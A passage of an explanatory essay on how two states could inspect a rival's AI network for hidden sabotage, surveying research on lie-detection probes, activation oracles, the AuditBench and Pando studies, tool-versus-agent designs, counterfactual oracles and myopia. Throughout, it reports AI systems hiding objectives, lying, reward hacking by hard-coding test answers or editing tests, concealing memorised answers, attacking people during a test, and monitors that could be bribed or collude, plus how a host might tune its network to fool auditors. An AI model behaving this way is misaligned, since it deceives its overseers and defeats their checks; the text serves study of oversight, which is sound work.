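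They then asked a language model to examine 100 patterns in the role-play activations and choose those that seemed to reflect deception in general. A probe restricted to 19 chosen patterns scored 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The experiment covered one small model and one training set, but it suggests that a capable AI could help design a probe, with only the probe going into the inspection. A and B would still have to test the probe, but they could use the AI's advice without trusting it.

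Some lies are hard to detect because an honest answer can have the same wording. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Both a lie and an honest denial can read "I do not know the answer." An existing probe scored 0.12 on this collection, meaning it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. The researchers built new detectors from role-play, but on these cases those also mostly responded to the wording. Another detector, built by comparing questions a model can answer with questions nobody can, distinguished lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third.

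At thresholds strict enough to flag only 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors tested caught half the lies on any model. The highest detection rate was 47%.

Suppose A and B used such a detector on ten thousand coding tasks. An honest network would set off about a hundred alarms, so a single alarm could not prove that the network had lied. B could instead compare alarm rates between code for its own companies and code for everyone else, and a clear difference would be hard to explain innocently. With that many tasks, a detector that misses half the lies might still be useful. But if it misses nearly all lies of this particular kind, more tasks will not help.

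The evidence closest to B's situation comes from models trained to lie, rather than told to in a prompt. For *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving built 13 such models at the UK's AI Security Institute. One believes that every user is female. It uses feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, but when asked, it denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers confirmed the models' beliefs by reading the reasoning that the models write before answering.

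The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, where 0.5 is guessing. On prompted lies, the median for detectors that use activations or the model's output probabilities was between 0.81 and 0.85. On models trained to lie, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the lie. A rival could train its network to leave the incriminating reasoning out.

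Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still contribute to a broader audit. They also found that a calibration error had inflated a well-known earlier result. The reported detection rate was at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, and the corrected rate is 73.2%.

Other results are more hopeful. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes an experiment by Mallen and Belrose, who trained models to make mistakes only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained only on prompts without "Bob" could still recover the right answers when the name was there. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes fitted only on compliant cases scored near zero on one test, while probes fitted on a mix of compliant and deceptive cases scored a perfect 1.000.

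A probe can be simple and powerful if it learns from the right examples. Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out that even evaluating a deception detector requires unambiguous examples of a model being honest and being deceptive. If A is guilty, only A has those examples.

### Hidden rules in 720 small models

Some tools for inspecting a network need no training examples. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on 720 copies of a small Google model that they had trained to follow hidden rules. Each rule gave a yes or no based on one to four of ten listed facts. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy, and the facts included the level of oversight and whether logging was on.

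A third of the models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant facts, and a third had learned no explanations. An AI analyst saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

| What the analyst had besides ten decisions | Truthful models | Models without explanations | Misleading models |
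|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| The best tool for looking inside | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

Asking a model works best if it is truthful. If it is misleading, its explanation does slight harm, and the best tool, a refinement of gradient attribution, gains less than four points. Gradient attribution calculates how much the decision would shift if each fact changed slightly. The other tools for inspecting the model's internals, including some that translate activations into words or labelled concepts, stayed within about two points of having no tool. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools mostly detected which fact the model had been given, and barely detected whether the model was using it.

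Neither A nor B could rig gradient attribution through training, because it is a fixed calculation with no learned numbers of its own. In *Pando*, however, a large language model had to turn the method's output into a rule, and that model would also belong to the trusted core.

A much simpler program scored 78.5% on misleading models, practically the same as the best tool for looking inside the network. It used only the ten decisions, but its designers had built in the form the rules took. It listed the rules of that form that fitted the decisions and took a vote among them. Knowing the form of the rules helped about as much as access to the network. A and B do not have that knowledge, because nobody can say in advance what form a hidden objective takes.

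The tests used small models and artificial rules, and the main comparison did not include activation oracles. Even so, when a rule depended on four facts and the model had learned no explanations, every method scored between 57% and 61%, where guessing would score about 50%. Zhong and colleagues treat failure in such an easy setting as a warning about real audits.

### When people cannot label the examples

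Suppose A and B do collect examples of sabotage. Security experts review thousands of programs and mark the ones with deliberate holes, and A and B train an interpreter to reproduce those marks from the network's activations. The interpreter might learn to detect that the network is planting a hole, or it might equally learn to detect that an expert would object to the code. Both methods give the same answers on programs the experts can judge, so the training can't favour the right one. They give different answers on holes that experts miss, which are the ones B most needs to know about.

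Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced a general version of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that predicts what cameras will show. If somebody tampers with the cameras so that everything looks fine during a disaster, the AI's predicted picture will look fine too, even if the AI has worked out what is really happening. People train a second system, a reporter, to answer questions using the AI's internal state. The reporter might become a "direct translator", which reports what the AI has worked out, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. If people can label only the cases they understand, neither makes errors in training.

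Training might even favour the human simulator, because predicting what a person would say may be easier than translating an unfamiliar network. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses attempts to prevent this, including rewarding reporters whose answers change when the AI's internal state changes, on the theory that a human simulator would ignore that state. But a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the pictures, so its answers would vary as required without being any more honest.

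In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that a training method that uses only feedback on a system's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, a system learns to answer questions about weather measurements, such as temperature and rainfall, and then has to answer a question about sunshine, which nobody measured. The result also covers systems that aren't agents, so making the interpreter non-agentic would not avoid the problem.

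The theorem shows that training on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest interpreter. It does not show that interpreters will usually be dishonest, and it does not apply to training methods that use more than behaviour. But it does apply when A and B train an interpreter by marking its answers right or wrong.

Making the interpreter smaller may help a little. A probe is too simple to predict an expert's opinion by itself, but A's network could already contain that prediction. A network that hides security holes well has to estimate what a reviewer would notice, and a probe could pick up that estimate by mistake. It would then report the obvious holes and miss the well-hidden ones. This worry is theoretical, but the detectors that followed the wording of a denial made a similar mistake.

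B could get better labels by training its own networks to commit sabotage. B would then know which programs contained planted holes, whether or not an expert could find them. An interpreter that works on B's networks might still fail on A's, and the sharp drop from prompted lies to trained ones is a reason for doubt.

### The best interpreter may be a copy of the network

An activation oracle usually starts as a copy of the network it will inspect, so it already uses the same internal representations. To measure how much this helps, Li and colleagues trained several models to describe the kinds of text that trigger particular patterns in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. They scored each description by how well it predicted the real activations, with 100 as a perfect match.

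The models had trained on patterns that earlier software had isolated, so whole activations were new to them. On these, Llama scored about 50 when explaining itself, while Qwen3-8B scored 21 when explaining Llama. A version of Llama nearly nine times larger scored 34, even after the researchers had trained a translation between the two models' activations. Self-explanation also needed less data. Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores with 0.8% of the training examples.

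In another test, the models had to predict how removing a planted hint would affect Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question. Qwen was exactly right about itself 83% of the time. Llama, trained on the same task, was right about Qwen 58% of the time.

Researchers disagree about what this means. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports an advantage: models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict it better than explanations from different model families did, even stronger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, calls the overall evidence on self-knowledge mixed. In one study it covers, models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that oracles do better on their own activations because they share the same internal representation,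 not because of anything like introspection.

A shared representation is enough to give A's weights the advantage, so A and B do not need to settle that dispute. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of Llama-3.1-8B, explained the later model's whole activations about as well as the later model did. A close relative may therefore work as well as the network itself, but A also owns the closest relatives of its secret network.

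Using a retrained copy of A's network as the interpreter creates problems for both sides. MacArthur and colleagues' procedure for warhead detectors lets the inspector take a copy home. Under that procedure, B would take home most of what A wants to protect. B would also be relying on weights that it suspects were trained for sabotage. It might ask for an interpreter made from a version that predates any sabotage training, but it has no way of knowing when that training began.

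An interpreter from outside would avoid these problems but be less accurate, though the gap may be small if its task is narrow. An AI judge gave the larger Llama's descriptions 74 out of 100 on the kind of pattern it had trained on, compared with 76 for the target model itself. The Llama fell far behind only on the unfamiliar whole activations. If the same held for sabotage, B or a neutral country could supply the weights for a single-task interpreter with little loss of accuracy. The hint test is evidence against this, because the outside model had trained for exactly that task and still finished 25 points behind.

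A probe doesn't need a language model. Its few thousand numbers contain very little information about A's network, so A might let B take a copy home. B couldn't do much with it at home, because testing a probe requires fresh activations from the network it was made for.

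## What is gained and lost if the interpreter is not an agent?

A probe reads the activations it receives, so somebody has to choose the prompts that produce them. A and B could write the whole list before the inspection, or they could let the interpreter pick each prompt based on the results of the last one. An interpreter that picks its own prompts is an agent and may also decide which tools to use and when to stop, while a non-agentic interpreter makes none of these decisions.

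Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agentic and a non-agentic interpreter from the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Both had to explain what particular parts of a small language model do. In each round, the agent studied its latest results, wrote down three to five possible explanations, and chose experiments to tell them apart. It continued until it was ready to give a final answer. The non-agentic version received the results of a fixed set of experiments and answered once.

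Since both versions run on the same weights, removing the agent's choices hardly shrinks the trusted core, but it does limit what the interpreter can do during the inspection. It also makes the inspection easier to repeat, because A and B can run the same list again if either doubts the result. A and B could also remove only some of the choices, for example by letting the interpreter write its own prompts but fixing its tools and time.

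### Tools that only give advice

The idea of making AI safer by removing its ability to act is older than today's language models. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised a charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

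Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. In this account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the calculation, with the likely effects and the alternatives. Because no step instructs the tool to bring anything about, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user.

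An interpreter needs data as well as calculation, and collecting data is an action. Karnofsky answered that the tool would treat its existing data as fixed and, if more data would help, tell people what to collect and why. People could later stop reviewing the kinds of request that had proved harmless. In A and B's inspection, the interpreter might finish its ten thousand coding tasks, report odd results on programs for power companies, and suggest two hundred more tasks of that kind.

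A non-agentic interpreter could follow leads this way, but with drawbacks. If A has to approve each suggestion, it can refuse the ones that might reveal what it wants to hide. If B sees the suggestions, it learns something about what the interpreter found inside A's network.

The institute's side replied the same year that most of the difficulty is hidden in the advice step. A program that explains its calculation has to choose among possible explanations, and the natural way to do so is to predict what each one would lead the user to believe. Mathematically, that is a search for the output with the right effect on a person, which is close to what an agent does. The program can't simply show everything either, because the full reason for a chess program's move, for example, is a tree of billions of positions. The institute's side accepted that an advice-only system might be the best design,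 but denied that giving only advice would make it safe.

This objection matters most for interpreters that write reports. If training rewards an interpreter for reports that inspectors find clear and convincing, it may learn to write convincing reports whether or not they are right. The objection matters much less for a probe, which computes a number by a fixed formula and doesn't choose between explanations.

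### Why an agent may find more

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose to agents because agents are more useful to the people who deploy them and better at working things out. An agent can choose which data to look at, what experiment to run and how long to think about a hard case. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool, since it can always decline to act, provided that it can learn when acting is pointless.

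An agent can need far fewer tests than a tool with a fixed list. Suppose A's network plants security holes in control software for electrical substations, but only above a certain voltage, and B wants to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth of the possible range. With a fixed list, B needs about 1,000 evenly spaced tests. An agent can test the middle of the range, see which half contains the cut-off, repeat with that half, and finish in about ten tests. Gwern cites a similar result for a simple learning problem, where the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

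The agent saves so much because it uses the result of each test to choose the next. If a trigger works like a password, however, the network behaves normally until somebody enters the exact phrase. Unless the activations reveal the trigger, an agent is then no more likely to find it than the same number of random tests. How much B loses by giving up an agent therefore depends on whether A's sabotage leaves partial clues.

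Gwern's argument that competition pushes companies to remove human checks is weaker here. If a human check takes half of a process's time, speeding up everything else can at most double the process's speed, so a company has good reason to remove the human. A and B, however, are not racing another inspection team, and either can veto a design. But Gwern also expects people to check a tool less as they come to trust it. If inspectors approved all of the interpreter's thousands of suggestions without reading them, the interpreter would be an agent in practice.

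A capable tool may also be more of an agent than its designers intended. Gwern notes that GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could already imitate agents well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book, argues that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

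An interpreter that only receives recorded activations and returns an answer has far fewer opportunities for harmful action than an agent. It could still slant its answer, though, and that would be enough to mislead B, so making the interpreter non-agentic doesn't establish that its answer is honest.

### Bounded services and a scientist that does not act

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) starts from what a task requires, using translation as an example. A translation system may benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but each job starts with one text and ends with another, and doesn't require plans beyond that. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service of this kind as one that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time.

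An inspection could be a service in this sense. A and B would give the interpreter one network, an agreed amount of computing and ten days, then take its report and erase the interpreter. Drexler also recommends keeping development separate from use, so that the product stays the same during and after testing. For A and B, this would mean freezing the interpreter before the inspection so that it could not learn from A's network.

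Drexler's services can include agents if their tasks are bounded. That suggests a compromise in which A and B limit an agent's time and resources without dictating its experiments. The compromise rests partly on Drexler's expectation that training a system for quality and efficiency will keep its computation focused on the task. Neither A nor B could confirm this from the time limit. Drexler's proposed research topics also include how evolutionary pressures might produce strategic behaviour in systems that are not nominally agents.

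In 2025, neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a stricter proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations without acting on the world. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both parts would track their uncertainty.

If such a system examined a security hole in code from A's network, it might say there is a 60% chance that the cause was careless training data, a 30% chance that it was deliberate sabotage and a 10% chance that it was something else. B would probably find that more useful than the unhedged answers of current activation oracles. But the probabilities would have to be honest, and the impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues applies here too if A and B train the system only on whether its answers are right.

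Bengio and colleagues also suggested using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's next action would be harmful and blocks it if the risk is too high. In an inspection, an agent could propose experiments and the guardrail could reject any that might leak A's weights. The two states would then have to trust both systems. The 2025 paper presented a research plan but no working system, so it does not measure how much interpretive power this design would keep.

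### Hard-coded tests, human auditors and AI auditors

Baker and colleagues turn the choice into a practical one for states. They describe three ways to run the technical tests in an AI agreement:

- A hard-coded test is software whose every step the parties specify in advance.
- Human auditors look at the results so far and design the next test themselves.
- AI auditors are agents that do the same job as the human auditors.

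Hard-coded tests require a lot of foresight, because the software has to handle whatever the host submits. Rules about the format of the host's code and data would help. Baker and colleagues design their technical proposals for such tests, cautiously assuming that neither human nor AI auditors may be available.

Human auditors can follow a lead, but to do so they have to see some of A's secrets, which they will remember. Baker and colleagues treat the amount that auditors see as adjustable, from a single yes or no about compliance to as many intermediate results as the auditors want. The parties could also physically isolate volunteer auditors, but A would have to worry for a long time about what the volunteers said after they went home.

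An AI auditor could investigate a suspicion in A's training data and then have its memory wiped, which is an advantage over human auditors. A would have to make sure that the wipe also covered the auditor's notes and logs. B could not later question the auditor about how it reached its verdict unless both sides kept a sealed record. Baker and colleagues were unsure when agents would be capable and reliable enough for this work. Agents have become much more capable since then, so reliability is now the bigger concern.

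Publishing a test lets outsiders look for flaws and can help both sides come to trust it, but it also lets a host study the test and learn to fool it. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be best to publish some details and keep others secret.

Hard-coded tests are the easiest to prepare for. If A knows the ten thousand coding tasks, it can train its network to write clean code on exactly those tasks. A and B could instead agree on a very large pool of tasks and draw from it at random after A has handed over the network, much as MacArthur and colleagues had inspectors draw warhead detectors at random. A would know what kind of task to expect but could not prepare for each one.

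An agent's prompts are harder to predict, but A can prepare for an agent too. If the two states built it together, A has a copy and could run it against its own network thousands of times, adjusting the network until the agent stopped finding anything. B could respond by keeping some of the agent's training or instructions secret, but then A would have to give a system it couldn't fully inspect access to its network's weights.

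### Do repeated experiments produce better explanations?

Researchers often study a network through "features", which are patterns that software has isolated from the network's activations. To describe a feature automatically, they usually show a language model the texts that activate the feature most strongly and ask what the texts have in common. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) compared this method, in which the model makes a single attempt, with an agent that revised its description up to four times.

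For each description, the agent wrote 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that should not, then ran them to test the description. One feature had seemed to respond to statements of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. After revision, the agent described it as responding to informal French in that kind of text. A fixed list of English prompts could not have corrected that mistake.

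Marin-Llobet and Ferrando scored all the descriptions on seven measures. A revised description came first for 64% of features when the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But a random ranking would put a revised description first 80% of the time, because four of them competed against one original. The revisions often resemble each other, which would lower that baseline, but the agent also had an advantage because the same measures guided its revisions and picked the winner. The French example is better evidence that repeated experiments help than these percentages.

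Haklay and colleagues compared their two versions on six tasks for which human researchers had already published explanations. The agent averaged about 14 tool calls for each part of the network it studied, but its explanations matched the published ones about as well as those from the version that answered once.

Haklay and colleagues give several reasons to be cautious about this tie. Some of the published answers are open to dispute. For example, experts had labelled one part as attending to the previous word, but in 150 fresh examples it gave the previous word the most attention only 42% of the time. The scoring also ignored how each version reached its answer, so the agent got no credit for testing its explanations on new kinds of sentence and refining them, which the other version could not do.

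Another problem was that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorized at least one of the published answers during training and could list the parts involved without running any experiment. It did not disclose this while working on the task. To test whether the model was using its results at all, the researchers mixed them with scrambled data. Both versions did nearly as well until scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mix, and then their accuracy fell sharply. Both therefore depended on the evidence but needed surprisingly little of it.

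The researchers also devised a check that needs no expert. If two parts of a network do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. By this measure, both versions grouped the parts better than chance but usually worse than the experts did, and neither version consistently beat the other. The results also varied a lot from run to run.

A and B have no equivalent of the swap test for a hidden objective. They would also have to decide in advance what to do if the same agent gave opposite verdicts on A's network on different days. The non-agentic version's answers varied too, so to prevent this they would have to fix not only the experiments but also how the interpreter turns results into a verdict.

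### Fifty-six models with something to hide

An inspector cares more about finding out how the whole network behaves than about explaining single parts of it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on that problem. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to disclose it. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is close to what B suspects of A's network.

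The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the suspect model in every run, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It chose its own experiments but had to stop after writing 25,000 tokens, or word fragments, and then make ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. That standard is generous for an arms inspection, because A would be unlikely to accept an accusation that came with nine wrong ones.

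| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User impersonation, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three tools without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected earlier by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
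| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the suspect model continues raw text outside its usual chat format. In user impersonation, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling forces it to start its reply with chosen words. None of these tools examines the network's internals.

The three tools did not help when the agent had to work out how to use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have produced anyway. The agent did much better when the researchers made part of its job routine by having a second model write a varied batch of prompts, run them all and give the agent the results.

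The agent still had to investigate what the routine found. One group of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everybody else normally. The agent rarely noticed this through chat alone. The user-impersonation routine made these models write users' messages, and the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then posed as staff from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A fixed test would have found it only if its designers had thought to vary the user's employer.

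Sheshadri and colleagues call the general problem a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that an agent can fail to reach the right conclusion even when a tool produces good evidence. Some tools misled the agent. Honesty steering adds a pattern to the activations that should make a model more honest, but the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. In other cases the agent had the right clue but did not recognize what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. A tool that labels features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding.

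Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a guess is easier than coming up with the right one. This suggests that an agent would do better in A and B's inspection than in AuditBench, because it would already know to look for sabotage and would only have to think of what would trigger it. The researchers, who used a small model, also expect the gap to narrow as agents become more capable.

Tools that look inside the network did worse than the best prompting tools. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Activation oracles were among the better ones: on one model biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle and in 1 of 16 with chat alone. On the models trained hardest to resist confession, the five tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

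### Results depend on how the test models learned to hide

Those differences came from the training. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models their behaviour with 40,000 invented documents that described it, and others with example conversations that displayed it. To stop confessions, they trained some models to imitate discreet answers, and for others they also penalised confessions directly. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and imitation, but only 22.2% on models trained with conversations and penalties.

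On that harder group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools than with chat alone, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. A state that wanted to hide an objective could read the same paper and pick the harder recipe, so the lower figure is more relevant for B. A real hidden objective might be harder still to find, because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, deliberate training on one narrow behaviour may leave traces that a more gradually acquired behaviour would not.

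Training can also distort the results in the other direction. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers often damage a model while planting a behaviour in it, and that tools then perform differently on it than they would on an undamaged model. They re-examined 80 of the small models that Zhong and colleagues had trained to follow hidden rules. The models' chat quality scores had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and some models could no longer give a reason for a decision because they had been trained to answer with a single word.

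Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models by a gentler method, using pairs of better and worse answers, and this restored much of the general ability the models had lost. The more a model recovered, the better its rule tended to show up in the logit lens, a simple tool that translates a network's intermediate computation into the words it makes most likely at that stage. In a separate set of 19 models with planted quirks, the logit lens also did better on models with more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

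So the poor showing of some internal tools in Zhong and colleagues' tests may partly reflect damaged models. It also matters for the practice networks that B might train to commit sabotage. If B trained them crudely, it could reject a good interpreter or put too much faith in a bad one. Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) · W₀ + q · W₁

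Here *W₀* stands for the original weights, *W₁* for the weights after training, and *q* for a number between 0 and 1. When *q* is 1, the model keeps the full planted behaviour and all the damage, and when *q* is 0, it is the original model. B would look for a value of *q* in between that kept the sabotage and left the network otherwise normal.

### An agent inside the host's data centre

Even if an agent found more than a fixed test, A would have good reasons to keep it out. Claude Mythos 5 attempted its attack on real people during a cybersecurity test. An inspection agent would work in a similar setting, a strange, closed environment with tools for attacking a network, and would have A's weights within reach. A could worry that the agent might reason its way into doing harm, even without believing that B had rigged it.

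B has to worry about a jailbreak planted in the target network's output. It might confuse a non-agentic interpreter and spoil one answer, whereas an agent might act on it, for example by dropping a line of investigation or altering its own records.

How dangerous an agent could be depends heavily on its tools. Haklay and colleagues built an agent that could write prompts and request experiments from a menu of four functions, and separate software ran the experiments. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system worked in a Python environment with a memory that lasted between tasks. A's engineers could thoroughly examine four functions, but not every program that an agent might write. Limiting the agent to a menu would therefore keep most of the benefit of letting it choose experiments while removing much of the freedom that A fears.

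The two states could also let an agent search, then check its findings with a fixed test. Suppose the agent reports that A's network leaves security holes whenever the customer is a power company in B. A and B could then run a thousand pairs of coding tasks that differ only in the customer's country. If the holes are equally common in both halves, the accusation fails, and A has not had to trust the agent to refute it.

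This arrangement helps B much less. When the agent reports that it found nothing, B has no finding to check and can't tell whether the agent searched badly or chose to ignore sabotage. Tests on B's own practice networks would measure the agent's miss rate only on those networks, and an agent that could tell them from A's network could behave differently on A's.

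## Would an interpreter that ignores the future have a reason to lie?

If an interpreter finds sabotage in A's network but still reports "clean", and nobody rigged it, the most likely reason is that it has a goal the false verdict would serve. Most such goals, like getting the network released or staying in use itself, would be achieved after the inspection. A myopic interpreter, which gives no weight to anything after its answer, would therefore have much less reason to lie. But researchers use "myopia" for several properties, and A and B can't check all of them.

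### Memory, training and motives

A and B could prevent the interpreter from keeping memory between runs by starting every run from the same frozen file and erasing everything else afterward. An outsider can check this if the interpreter runs in a sealed environment that both sides have examined. But a system without memory can still care about the future, just as people who write wills care about events they won't see.

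The training signal may reward only the current answer. An outsider can check this too, by reading the training code and repeating the run, if the builder shares the whole training recipe.

The interpreter's own reasoning may give no weight to later effects. That property, called myopia, would keep it honest, but nobody knows how to check for it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) describes a way to enforce or verify myopia inside a model as "a huge success" if found, but identifies no clear way to do it.

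A myopic interpreter may still make predictions about the future. To judge whether a piece of code is sabotage, it has to work out what the code would do once a power company installed it.

### The argument from myopia to honesty

The argument has four steps:

1. A false "clean" verdict could help the target network, which A would then deploy. It could also help A, which would gain a way into B's systems, or later copies of the interpreter, which the two states might keep using.
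2. All of these benefits arrive after the interpreter has answered.
3. A myopic interpreter gives them no weight, so it cares only about its score for the present answer.
4. If a true verdict has a higher expected score than a false one, the interpreter has no reason to give the false one.

Suppose the interpreter chooses the answer with the highest value of *s* + *γL*, where *s* is the expected score now, *L* is the later benefit and *γ* is the weight it gives to the future. If a true verdict has an expected score of 0.9 and no later benefit, while a lie has an expected score of 0.2 and a later benefit of 5, the interpreter lies when *γ* is above 0.14. If the lie's later benefit is 1,000, it lies when *γ* is above 0.0007. An interpreter that gives the future very little weight may therefore still lie if the later benefit is large enough.

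*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies similar reasoning to a model that monitors another copy of itself. If the monitor wants only a high reward for its current task, it gains nothing by hiding the copy's misbehaviour and risks a low reward, because developers might use that case in training. An activation oracle made from A's network would be in the same position, so myopia could make it less likely to protect that network. This prediction is theoretical and depends heavily on step 4.

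An interpreter that ignores the future has one less reason to lie, but its scoring must still reward it for telling the truth. Redwood Research expects its monitor to stop reporting misbehaviour that is too subtle for developers to confirm, because the monitor would no longer expect a reward for reporting it. If the interpreter did the same, B would miss the best-hidden sabotage. A and B can score the interpreter accurately only on practice networks with known sabotage. If it could distinguish these from A's network, it might give whichever verdict on A's network it expected the scorers to like.

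### When should the interpreter get its score?

A and B could delay the score until better evidence appears. If they don't, the interpreter may learn to write reports that only look good. Arun's 2026 proposal *Recursive forecasting*, also published by Redwood, illustrates this with an imaginary model called Requiem. Its developers could check its forecasts against events only up to about a month ahead, and they graded its longer forecasts on how good they looked. Requiem's short forecasts are excellent, but its forecast of an election three months away is polished and unreliable.

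Arun suggests replacing the long forecast with a chain of short ones. In August the model predicts its September forecast, in September it predicts its October forecast, and in October it predicts the election result. Each forecast is scored against the next one, and the last against the real result. Arun offers no experiments. The chain also works only if somebody eventually learns the truth, and B might not learn it until A used the sabotage.

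Scoring an answer late also lets whoever controls the scoring by then influence the interpreter. Redwood Research warns that a misbehaving model might promise to reward its monitor after taking control. A myopic interpreter would ignore a promise of future favours, but it might respond to a promise to raise its score for the current answer. A and B therefore face a trade-off, since an early score rewards answers for looking right and a late one is easier for others to corrupt.

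### Verdicts that seem to prove themselves right

Late scoring also allows the verdict to affect the evidence. A "clean" verdict may lead B to stop looking, so no evidence of sabotage turns up and the verdict counts as correct, even though it didn't change the network's weights. Public forecasts can change the outcome itself. In one of Arun's examples, an AI predicts that competing laboratories will speed up their work, and each laboratory speeds up because it has seen the prediction.

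Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove the incentive for such answers. They use "oracle" in an older sense, for any AI that can act only by answering questions. Their counterfactual oracle gets a score only when nobody reads its answer:

1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random event decides whether to hide it.
2. Usually the answer isn't hidden. The oracle receives a score of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
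3. Occasionally the answer is hidden. Nobody ever reads it, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it.

The oracle can't improve its score by influencing readers, because it gets no score when there are readers. It does best by answering as if nobody will read the answer. The score is

*I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it isn't, *F* is the real outcome, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a rule that rewards honest estimates. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)². Suppose *F* is 1 if a network contains sabotage and 0 if it doesn't, and the oracle thinks there is a 30% chance of sabotage. An answer of 0.3 costs it 0.21 on average, while a flat 0 costs it 0.30.

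Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual oracle design on forecasts for 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. An oracle scored on public forecasts could be right about this company by forecasting 10.5, because that forecast would produce a profit of 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its public forecasts remained wrong because it was predicting what would have happened if nobody had seen them.

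That last drawback wouldn't matter to A and B, because the network either contains sabotage or doesn't, whatever the verdict. But to score the hidden verdicts, somebody has to find out the truth by other means. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the hidden answers are scored. They also warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then asking another oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and take the second's influence into account.

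A and B have no independent way to learn the truth about A's network, but they know the truth about practice networks before the interpreter answers. Reading the interpreter's verdict on a practice network therefore can't affect its score, so they don't need to hide it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning. That would avoid throwing away real verdicts, but A and B would still need a reliable way to train and check the interpreter.

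### Why myopic training may not produce myopic reasoning

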